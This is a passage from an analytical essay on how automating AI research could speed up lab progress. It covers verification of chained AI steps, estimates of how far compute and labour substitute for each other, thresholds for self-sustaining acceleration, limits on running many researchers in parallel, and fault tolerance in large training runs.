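It also requires the same person to do the automated task and the remaining ones. A researcher who no longer writes code may choose experiments more carefully, but the engineers who run the cluster gain no time. The rest of the lab benefits only if staff can move to other stages of the work. Workers' slow movement between tasks similarly holds back growth in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation in the whole economy.

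Some field evidence supports the focus mechanism, though it comes from a very different kind of work. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports an experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan goods and collect payment. When they scanned faster, they spent longer on payments. The experiment supported the claim that people put more effort into the tasks that automation leaves them.

The second machine can be worth more than the first because freed time improves all the remaining tasks. The table continues the example with five tasks and machines that match the worker's original quality. The last column assumes that each machine costs 1.7 times the value of the original output.

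| Tasks automated | Output | Change from the previous row | Output minus cost of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 2.44 | +1.44 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 4.63 | +2.19 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 6.25 | +1.62 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 5 | −1.25 | −1.80 |

At this price, one machine loses money but two together pay for themselves, so a firm that considered each task separately would automate nothing. As machines get cheaper, the best number to buy jumps from zero to two. Gans and Goldfarb show that this can happen even when the machines improve smoothly. The fourth machine lowers output because it replaces a worker who would by then be doing that task 2.5 times as well as before.

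*Workflows and Automation* gives a different reason for such jumps. People may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at related tasks that the machine can't do. For example, a researcher might keep reading raw web pages to stay good at judging data filters. Automating the first few tasks in such a group then adds little, and most of the gain comes when the rest are automated too.

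### Checking a chain of AI steps

People also have to check what AI produces, and this too favours automating neighbouring steps together. In the model of Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, work is a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or let AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, in which case the person checks only the last one. If the result is wrong, AI repeats the whole chain until it succeeds. The expected human time is

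time to check the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where q is now the probability that AI gets a step right. Kremer's product appears again, but a mistake now leads to another attempt instead of a spoiled product.

Suppose each check takes a person an hour, AI gets each of five steps right 95% of the time, and it redoes any work that fails a check. Checking every step takes 5.3 hours on average, while checking only at the end takes 1.3. If AI gets each step right only half the time, checking every step takes 10 hours and checking only at the end takes 32. Better AI may therefore save little human time until it is reliable enough for people to stop checking between steps.

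A chain can even include a step that AI does badly. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. AI gets the first right 95% of the time, but checking it takes 25 units of time, the same as doing it by hand. AI gets the second right only 30% of the time, and a person can do it in 6 units. The third is easy for AI. If each step is given to whichever of the two needs less human time, the total is 35.4 units. Letting AI do all three takes only 15.6 units because nobody has to do or check the first step, even though the chain succeeds only about once in four attempts.

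The model assumes that attempts use no resources and that the final check catches every failure, but neither assumption is safe in an AI lab. If the chain includes training an AI model, every attempt uses experimental compute. In the example, compute equivalent to about 5 units per attempt would cancel the saving. The final check could also miss a failure. An agent that prepares data, trains a small model and writes up the results could mislabel the data at the start and still deliver a convincing report.

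Demirer and colleagues tested the model on records of which job tasks people give to AI. AI did neighbouring steps together far more often than expected by chance. It was also more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it did the steps on either side. They used two sets of workflows, one with steps in an order documented by practitioners and the other in an order generated by a language model. Neither set is specific to AI labs, where a failed attempt can cost much more than in an office.

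### Faults in a training run

The damage a fault does in a lab depends largely on when someone notices it. In one version of Kremer's model, production happens in stages, and workers can reject a defective item before anyone does more work on it. A mistake at a late stage destroys a more valuable item, so the most reliable people should work there. Rembrandt, for example, let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, then painted the face and hands himself. A mistake in the large training run is similarly damaging, because the run uses up weeks of computing time as well as the results of the research and data stages.

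Suppose an error gets through the invented lab's 15-day data stage. The lab loses at most 15 days if someone finds the error before the 47-day training run, but may lose 62 if someone finds it afterwards. A fault that people catch and repair causes only a delay, which belongs in Amdahl's formula. Kremer's product describes the faults that reach the finished model.

Some data errors are much easier to repair than others. If a filter wrongly discards every page that contains computer code, engineers have to train the finished model further on code, which may recover much of the loss, or go back to an earlier checkpoint. If benchmark questions have leaked into the training text, the model may be hardly any worse, but its scores on those benchmarks no longer measure how good it is.

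Hardware failures that stop a run are comparatively harmless, because software can restart it from a recent checkpoint, as the K2 Team's did. A silent numerical bug is more dangerous. If the training software rounds some very small numbers to zero, for example, the model still improves, but less than it should. Its prediction error falls smoothly, so no alarm goes off, and engineers have no correct run to compare it with. If they find the bug in the fifth week, they have to go back to a checkpoint from before it took effect, and if it was there from the start, no such checkpoint exists.

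A misleading test can lead a lab to make bad decisions even when it leaves the model's parameters intact. Kremer also assumes that mistakes are independent, but if researchers use one flawed benchmark to choose the filter, the data mix and the training method, all three choices may be wrong in the same direction. Lowering only the quality of evaluation in the formula would then understate the damage. Faster research could add to the damage, because the more candidates a lab puts through a flawed test, the more likely it is that the winner scored highest because of the flaw.

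### When only the best result counts

Kremer's model fits the early search for ideas badly, because many mediocre attempts can replace one excellent attempt, which the model assumes is impossible. A failed experiment usually uses only a small training run and some of a researcher's time, and the lab can drop the idea. If each idea has a 10% chance of working, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 65% of the time, and fifty will do so more than 99% of the time.

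Jones's CES function fits better when its exponent r approaches infinity, because output then approaches the largest input instead of the smallest. Jones calls this a "superstar" production function. In this case, AI that generates many more ideas can help a lab even if the average idea gets worse, as long as the best one gets better.

The lab still has to recognise the best idea. In the earlier example, a researcher who tried ten ideas and always identified the best one got an idea worth about 2.5 times the average. If errors in the trials vary as much as the ideas' values do, the expected value of the chosen idea falls to about 2.1 times the average. Trying a hundred ideas with equally noisy trials raises it to about 2.8, so under these assumptions testing ten times as many ideas helps more than making the trials perfect. But the chosen idea then goes into a single dataset and a single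 large training run, where one uncaught mistake can destroy most of its value.

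## Statistical estimates: researchers against computing power

The limits worked out so far depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution, whose values were all assumed. Economists have tried to measure it for one pair of inputs, research labour and computing power. AI could multiply a lab's research labour within months, but adding processors means waiting for factories and power lines. If better thinking can make up for missing experiments, research can speed up a great deal on the processors a lab already has. Otherwise, a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold back the research stage itself, before any idea reaches the data engineers.

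Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from figures on four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They had 27 observations, one per company per year, although the periods they list add up to only 25. They did not measure what the research achieved. Instead, they looked at how each company changed its mix of compute and staff as prices changed. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. A company that minimises its costs will respond by using more compute per employee, and the strength of that response gives σ:

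log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute).

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and a fixed stock of processors would set no upper limit on what a lab could achieve by adding research labour.

This equation treats an hour on a given processor as equally useful in every year. To allow for the objection that useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, Whitfill and Wu also tried a version that counts near-frontier experiments, whose size keeps pace with the lab's training runs for released models. The number a lab can afford is its research compute divided by its training compute, times a fixed factor for how far researchers can scale an experiment down. If they can trust results from runs a thousandth of full size, the factor is 1,000. The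 equation gains a term:

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × log(training compute).

With this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows with them.

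### One set of figures, two answers

Both answers rest on the fact that wages made up a shrinking share of the companies' research spending, while compute made up a growing share. Compute got cheaper per operation, so its growing share means the companies bought far more of it, as buyers do with substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If compute is measured in such experiments, its growing share means the companies cut back by less than the price rose, as buyers do with complements.

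A hypothetical company shows how large the difference can be. Over some years, its headcount grows tenfold, its research and training compute each grow 1,000-fold, and the price of a computing operation relative to wages falls to a tenth of what it was.

| | Counting operations | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100-fold |
| Quantity per employee | Rises 100-fold | Falls to a tenth |
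| Spending on compute relative to wages | Rises tenfold | Rises tenfold |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. They think the data are better for the version that counts operations. But if that version were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

That test is weaker than it sounds because of how Whitfill and Wu measured research compute. They had almost no figures for it, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the longer equation, and adding it would probably have changed the estimate whichever version was right. The fixed ratio also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which leaves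 only headcounts to compare. A σ near zero then means only that, for a given amount of training compute, companies did not employ fewer people when labour was more expensive relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

In the invented example, even a modest change in the ratio of research compute to training compute noticeably changes the implied σ. If research compute had grown three times as much as training compute, σ would be 2.5 when compute is counted in operations and 0.26 when it is counted in experiments. If research compute had grown only a third as much as training compute, σ would be 1.5 and 0.74, respectively.

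The other data have weaknesses too. The headcounts include operations and product staff. The wage data come partly from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which processors each company was using in each year. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because something that makes researchers more productive could raise both their wages and the compute they use. As a check, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers to isolate changes in pay that came from outside the company, and the results hardly changed.

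Other checks moved the first estimate more. With data from 2020 onwards, it fell to 1.49 (standard error 0.67), so it could easily be below 1. With a different calculation of the price of compute, it was 0.89, which would make compute and labour mild complements. The difference between 0.89 and 2.58 is important because the limits in earlier sections exist only when σ is below 1, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. The second estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 throughout.

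Whitfill and Wu estimated σ to judge whether a software-only intelligence explosion is possible, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating without more hardware. If σ is above 1, it is possible as long as extra research effort pays off well enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If σ is below 1, compute caps what extra research effort can achieve, and progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. If discoveries did that, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

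### Why compute might hold research back less

Before this estimate, people borrowed values of σ from other industries. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing and argued that limited compute would soon stop a software-only explosion. Tom Davidson replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He gave labour and compute equal weight in a CES function and calculated how fast AI software could improve if labour became unlimited and compute stayed fixed. This limit is the same as for a slow stage that has a weight of one half and that no staff can leave.

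| σ | Maximum speed, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | No limit |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. He concludes that σ in AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

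The argument depends heavily on the judgement about the maximum, which comes from reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not from measurement. The maximum also depends on the weight given to compute. A commenter raised a related objection that the calculation implicitly assumes something about how scarce compute is today. Tadepalli cites an estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. With that weight, the maximum at a σ of 0.83 is less than 8 instead of 32. Someone who agrees with Davidson that a maximum below 10 is implausible would then have to accept a σ above 0.83.

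Davidson has better grounds for distrusting the borrowed estimates. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best instead of the median, and the median answer was six times. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. A factory might take years, but Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

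Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments at that level. Whitfill and Wu's second version excludes this gain, because the same algorithm also makes the large training runs more efficient. A lab that spends the saving on more capable models can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. Davidson answers that this number has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Progress in algorithms has not slowed, as it should have if near-frontier experiments were essential.

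This is good evidence against a σ of exactly zero but weaker evidence against a value such as 0.5, because the number of researchers was growing at the same time and could have made up for part of the loss. Past progress may also have depended on growing compute in another way. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Tadepalli summarises, retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They attributed a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to the innovations they studied, but only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. Most of the gain came from methods that help large models much more than small ones. A lab with a fixed stock of processors might have found fewer of these methods, or had less use for them.

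Davidson's final reason is that a lab needs only one route to better AI. Some methods require large experiments, but others may rely on small trials, better software around an existing model, or data that models generate themselves. Researchers would choose whichever route made the best use of plentiful labour. He put the chance of a software explosion despite limited compute at 10 to 40%, defining an explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year.

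Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute mixed. The group includes academics and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. They accept that an intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but say nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but these models may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

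### How labs use their compute

Records of how labs spend their compute would help, but few are public. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the main estimates. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experimental compute, defined broadly as all training that did not directly affect the model in a public product. Denain and Wu (March 2026) estimated similar shares for Chinese companies, as did Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) for the Olmo 3 models.

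You's estimate implies nine units of research compute for every unit of final training, while the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used implies one unit of research compute for every three of final training. The two ratios differ 27-fold, although the sources may define research and training differently. An error in the ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio had stayed the same throughout, because it would change only the constant in the equation. But there is little reason to be confident about how the ratio changed over a decade when two figures for the same company in the same year are so far apart.

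Spending a large share of the research budget on compute for experiments does not prove that compute is the binding constraint. If a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from having 1% more of that input. With two-thirds of spending on compute, 1% more compute would raise research effort by 0.67%, and 1% more labour would raise it by 0.33%. An extra dollar would produce the same gain whether spent on compute or labour, since otherwise the company would move money from one to the other. These figures hold only for small changes, and the effect of 100 times as much research labour depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which can't be estimated from one year's accounts.

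AI agents also use processors that experiments need, so a lab that runs more AI researchers has fewer processors left to test their ideas. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the share itself, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what any lab spends on inference compute for research.

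Experiments inside labs could measure σ much better than past spending can. Ho and Whitfill called for such experiments in the title of their 2025 essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Random assignment would prevent bias if the most promising projects usually get more of both. Such a trial would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

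The survey would be cheap but would probably not settle much. If labour and compute have equal weight, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.33 when σ is 0.5, by 1.41 when σ is 1 and by 1.5 when the two are perfect substitutes. Few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish these cases. With ten times the labour, the figures are 1.8, 3.2 and 5.5. A trial might be able to detect differences that large, and AI agents make a tenfold increase affordable. A lab could use the same design to study other stages by giving randomly chosen teams extra data engineers or reviewers.

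### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Without a reliable σ, economists can still ask how much better AI has to make research before progress speeds up by itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that gets faster with no growth in staff, hardware or other outside inputs. Suppose a lab discovers methods that halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. It can use the saving to train a better model, which then helps with research. But the easiest discoveries have gone, so the next halving takes more effort. Progress accelerates only if the better model adds more research effort than the growing difficulty uses up. As a formula, the condition is

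return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues take both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs to have tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling a model's training compute has typically raised its score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. Research effort must therefore more than double for every 4.5 points, or rise by about 15% per point.

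They compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the productivity gain so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Staff at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so the loop does not yet appear strong enough to sustain itself. The gain would have to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

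The comparison could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and note that it measures the productivity of people, only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and compute for the rest, making labour four times as productive raises research effort by about 3% per point, not 9%. But 9% is an average, and recent gains may have been larger. If productivity had doubled over just the last four points, the gain would have been 17% per point, above the threshold.

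The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, and the threshold depends on which one is used in their formula.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (base training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (base training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
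| 3-fold (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. At most, the calculation shows that the feedback is close to the threshold on some reasonable assumptions and far below it on others.

Even if a lab crossed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, leading to what they call "growth spurts". In one version of their model, training relies on two necessary processes, and the compute costs of the two add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency A is given by

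1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose each process uses half the compute and AI improves only the second. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total compute required from 1 to 0.55, so A rises by a factor of 1.8. Another tenfold improvement brings the total gain only to 1.98, and it can never exceed 2. This is Amdahl's law again, with compute in place of time. Progress can accelerate while the second process still uses much of the compute, then stall until AI starts to improve the first.

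A natural limit can also end a spurt. If the programs that run on a GPU use half of its theoretical speed, better programming can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when making a trained model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

The same algebra would apply to stages of a lab's work whose costs or delays add up. A lab that automated research but not data work could see such a spurt, but the 15% threshold does not show where it would end. For that calculation, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI agents and experimental compute into a single quantity of research effort, and leave out evaluation and review. They also assume that better models feed back into research continuously, whereas a real lab has to finish and test a model before it can rely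 on it.

### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli's model separates capability and efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues combine in one measure of capability. He defines capability more narrowly, as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. With staff and processors fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

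As in the invented lab, human-only work limits output if only efficiency improves, and the supply of AI labour limits output if only capability improves. For each condition, Tadepalli calculates a return, which is the number of doublings a lab gets from each doubling of its cumulative research effort. This return has to exceed 1.

He combines four estimates of how fast efficiency grew into a rate of 0.92 a year, on a scale where a doubling is 0.69. Research staff at leading labs has grown by 0.86 a year on the same scale. The return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which is barely enough.

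Estimating the return for capability takes more steps because nobody has a full list of research tasks to count. Tadepalli uses time horizons from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's tasks, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. From the spread of task lengths, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that had still needed people. As the human share of the work shrinks, the limit on research output rises, and it rises faster when σ is higher. With his baseline σ of 0.61, the return is 3.45.

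Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. In another 37% only the return for capability did, in 7% only the return for efficiency did, and in the remaining 7% neither did. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect scattered and noisy data. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations.

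The value of σ matters little in Tadepalli's model. Learning it exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 45% for the growth of efficiency. Earlier, a small change in σ moved the invented lab's limit from 44 to about 130, but that lab had a fixed share of human work. In Tadepalli's model the share keeps shrinking, so the limit keeps rising whatever σ is. Even at a σ of zero, his other baseline figures give a capability return of 1.35. σ would matter more if the human share shrank more slowly. His estimate of the spread of task lengths rests on only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. If he includes tasks of one to four hours, each doubling of the horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. With that figure and a σ of zero, the return is 0.54.

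Like Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, the efficiency result is close to the boundary between accelerating and slowing progress, and leaving out experimental compute may have put it on the wrong side of that boundary. The estimates of past progress come from years when labs were rapidly adding processors for experiments, but the 0.86 figure covers only staff. In an appendix, Tadepalli gives an alternative figure of 1.15 that includes experimental compute as a research input. With that figure, the efficiency return falls to 0.80, and progress on fixed hardware would slow down.

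This problem affects most estimates of the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI. They calculate that, if AI did all the research and nothing else got in the way, such returns would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. But they warn that the estimates may be too high because compute was growing at the same time, and for two of the three areas the range of uncertainty extends below 1.

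The measure of capability also fits research better than the rest of a lab's work. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. A manager may need only a minute to sign a release decision, so that task would have counted as automated long ago in the model, even though the lab deliberately keeps it for a person. The 47-day training run is not a human task, so it does not appear in the model.

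### Many researchers at once

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. Most models of AI research account for some duplicated effort but have no point at which extra researchers stop helping. For example, if a lab's pace rises with the square root of its research labour, 1,000 times the labour makes it about 32 times faster, and a million times the labour makes it 1,000 times faster.

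In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. Two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would, whereas two factories can make twice as many robots as one. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. As an example, he says that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

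Trammell therefore adds another input, the technology for working in parallel, such as tools that coordinate teams of AI agents. Research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. If the technology improves as fast as the research force grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion may take longer, or progress may settle at a higher but steady rate.

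AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so a million of them may propose many of the same experiments. He suggests testing larger and larger groups of agents on one well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find out when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. He says researchers have barely studied the question.

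Coordination cannot shorten experiments or large training runs, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. According to Chan and colleagues, large runs can take three months or more. A lab could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its base training, or by training more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either approach could help.

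## Training logs and cluster records: the infrastructure stage

The staff who operate a lab's cluster can shorten a large training run by a limited amount. They divide the processors among teams and decide which waiting jobs start first. When a run stops or slows down, they look for the faulty machine and replace it. They also make training code faster, partly by writing kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a GPU.

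AI could eventually take over most of the thinking in infrastructure work, such as debugging, monitoring runs and writing kernels. It could also shorten fault recovery and queue times, although both depend partly on machines. It can't do much about the computation itself, the delivery of new chips or the supply of power. Developers have published enough records for rough estimates of some of these delays.

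### Keeping a run going

The GPUs in a large training run usually work in step. They exchange results after each batch of text, and none can continue until all have finished, so one broken GPU can stop thousands. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports on 54 days of Meta's base training for a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times, and Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. GPU problems made up 58.7% of the unexpected stops, including 30.1% from failures of the GPUs or the links between them and 17.2% from their memory, according to figures repeated in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

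Even so, the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Software handled almost all the restarts, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times.

Other developers were behind Meta at that point. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) studies records from March to August 2023 from two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, with a total of 4,704 GPUs. In the first months, the laboratory's developers restarted failed runs by hand, sometimes at night. After a machine failed, the median time to restart was 21.5 minutes, but the average was 103 minutes. After a network error, the median was about 7 minutes and the average was nearly ten hours. A few very slow restarts must therefore have caused most of the delay.

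Automation has since spread. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of newly introduced AI processors where interruptions lasted an average of 2.52 hours in March, when operators did everything by hand. By July, software that followed fixed rules had cut the average to less than ten minutes. According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), software handled all 20 faults in that Chinese model's training run, and 98.48% of the time contributed to the final model.

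The largest developers have also changed how training runs recover from hardware faults. In Google's run for *Gemini 2.5* (2025), hardware failed several times an hour, but training continued with fewer chips instead of waiting for a replacement. Each failure delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the old method.

| Run | Processors | Share of time | What the share measures |
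|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, published 2024 | Up to 16,384 GPUs | Over 90% | Useful training |
| ByteDance, published 2025 | 9,600 GPUs | Up to 97% | Productive training |
| Gemini 2.5, published 2025 | Several groups of 8,960 Google chips | 93.4% | Computing, including about 4.5% of steps that were replays or rollbacks |
| Meta, published 2026 | About 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% | Effective training |

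Because these shares are already high, better fault handling can save little time. If 90% of a 47-day run is useful training, removing every interruption would save 4.7 days and make the run 1.11 times as fast. At 97%, it would save 1.4 days.

Failures may matter more on the very largest clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes at that size. Restarting everything takes up to ten minutes, partly because the GPUs need about 200 seconds to reconnect with each other, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. That leaves only 44% of the time for training, so a cluster three times as large as Meta's 32,000-GPU one would do only about 1.4 times as much work. Salpekar and colleagues therefore split the cluster into groups, so that the others can keep training while one recovers.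 They measured a stall of three minutes instead of ten on 98,000 GPUs, which raises the share of time spent training to 80% and the work done to about 2.6 times that of the 32,000-GPU cluster.

The 18-minute figure may be too pessimistic. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on the 32,000-GPU job, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight GPUs per server. At the newer rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 50 minutes, and even if each recovery took ten minutes, 80% of the time would be left for training. Recovery methods matter as much as failure rates. *Leto* (2026) simulates up to 131,072 GPUs with a failure every ten minutes. Its method keeps 95–96% of the time for training if every failure is of the kind it was designed for, but an existing method keeps 83–85%. Infrastructure engineers can therefore make a large difference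 while a lab moves to a bigger cluster, but a much smaller one once the cluster runs smoothly.

### Debugging, monitoring and faster code

Most faults produce an error message. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, studied three months of incidents across 778,135 training jobs. They report that faults with a clear error message take about a minute to notice and 2 to 15 minutes to trace. Faults without one made up more than 10% of incidents and could take far longer. Engineers needed over an hour and a half to diagnose one job that had stopped making progress and, in another case, more than eight hours of stress tests to find a GPU that was silently giving wrong results.

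Meta had similar trouble on its 32,000-GPU job. Wrong or impossible numbers caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, and engineers traced them to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. An AI agent could read the logs and form a theory much faster, but it would still have to wait for the stress tests.

A better method can avoid much of that wait. Google used to need many hours to find a chip that made silent errors, and then had to repeat many possibly corrupted steps. In the Gemini 2.5 run, its software immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the chips' intermediate answers. It found faulty chips within minutes while repeating only 0.25% of all steps. About 6% of these repeats involved a real hardware error.

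Engineers also stop runs on purpose. At ByteDance, 17.3% of incidents were deliberate restarts to change code or data. One job on 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in ten days, partly for such changes and partly because of faults. New code also brings new faults. In a month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses to the engineers' own code. If AI speeds up research, engineers will have more changes to put into a running job and more reasons to stop it. ByteDance limits these stops by holding some changes back until a fault has stopped the run anyway.

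Automatic restarts do not help when the fault is still there. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Lablup reports on 12 series of automatic restarts on a 504-GPU cluster that it worked on with four other organisations. Only four of the series ended with a working run. Manual recovery did worse, with a success rate of 12.5% and a median downtime of 3.3 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for automatic restarts. Twelve series are too few to be sure that the automation caused the difference.

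AI can already diagnose some failures. Shanghai AI Laboratory used GPT-4 to read error logs that its fixed rules could not interpret. It estimated that the whole system cut manual intervention by about 90%, but said this was not a rigorous assessment. *AutoRL* (2026) describes AI agents that supervised a reinforcement-learning run, in which a coding model learned by trial and error on automatically scored tasks. The run used 224 GPUs and failed repeatedly, but the agents repaired and restarted it, and the model's scores kept rising. Even so, 79 training steps took 14.7 days, or about four and a half hours each.

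Faster code may speed up training more than fewer interruptions would, because a GPU can be busy and still run well below its theoretical speed. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that fixing a mismatch between number formats made training on its cluster 13.7% faster, and that skipping some unnecessary calculations improved performance by another 14.5%. If the two gains multiply, training ran about 1.3 times as fast. Ettinger and colleagues made reinforcement learning for the Olmo models four times as fast through several improvements to their software and methods. Less improvement is possible where engineers have already tuned the code. ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55.2% of its GPUs' theoretical speed on 12,288 GPUs, so perfect code for the same calculations could make it at most 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup on a small training program is therefore weak evidence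 about large runs.

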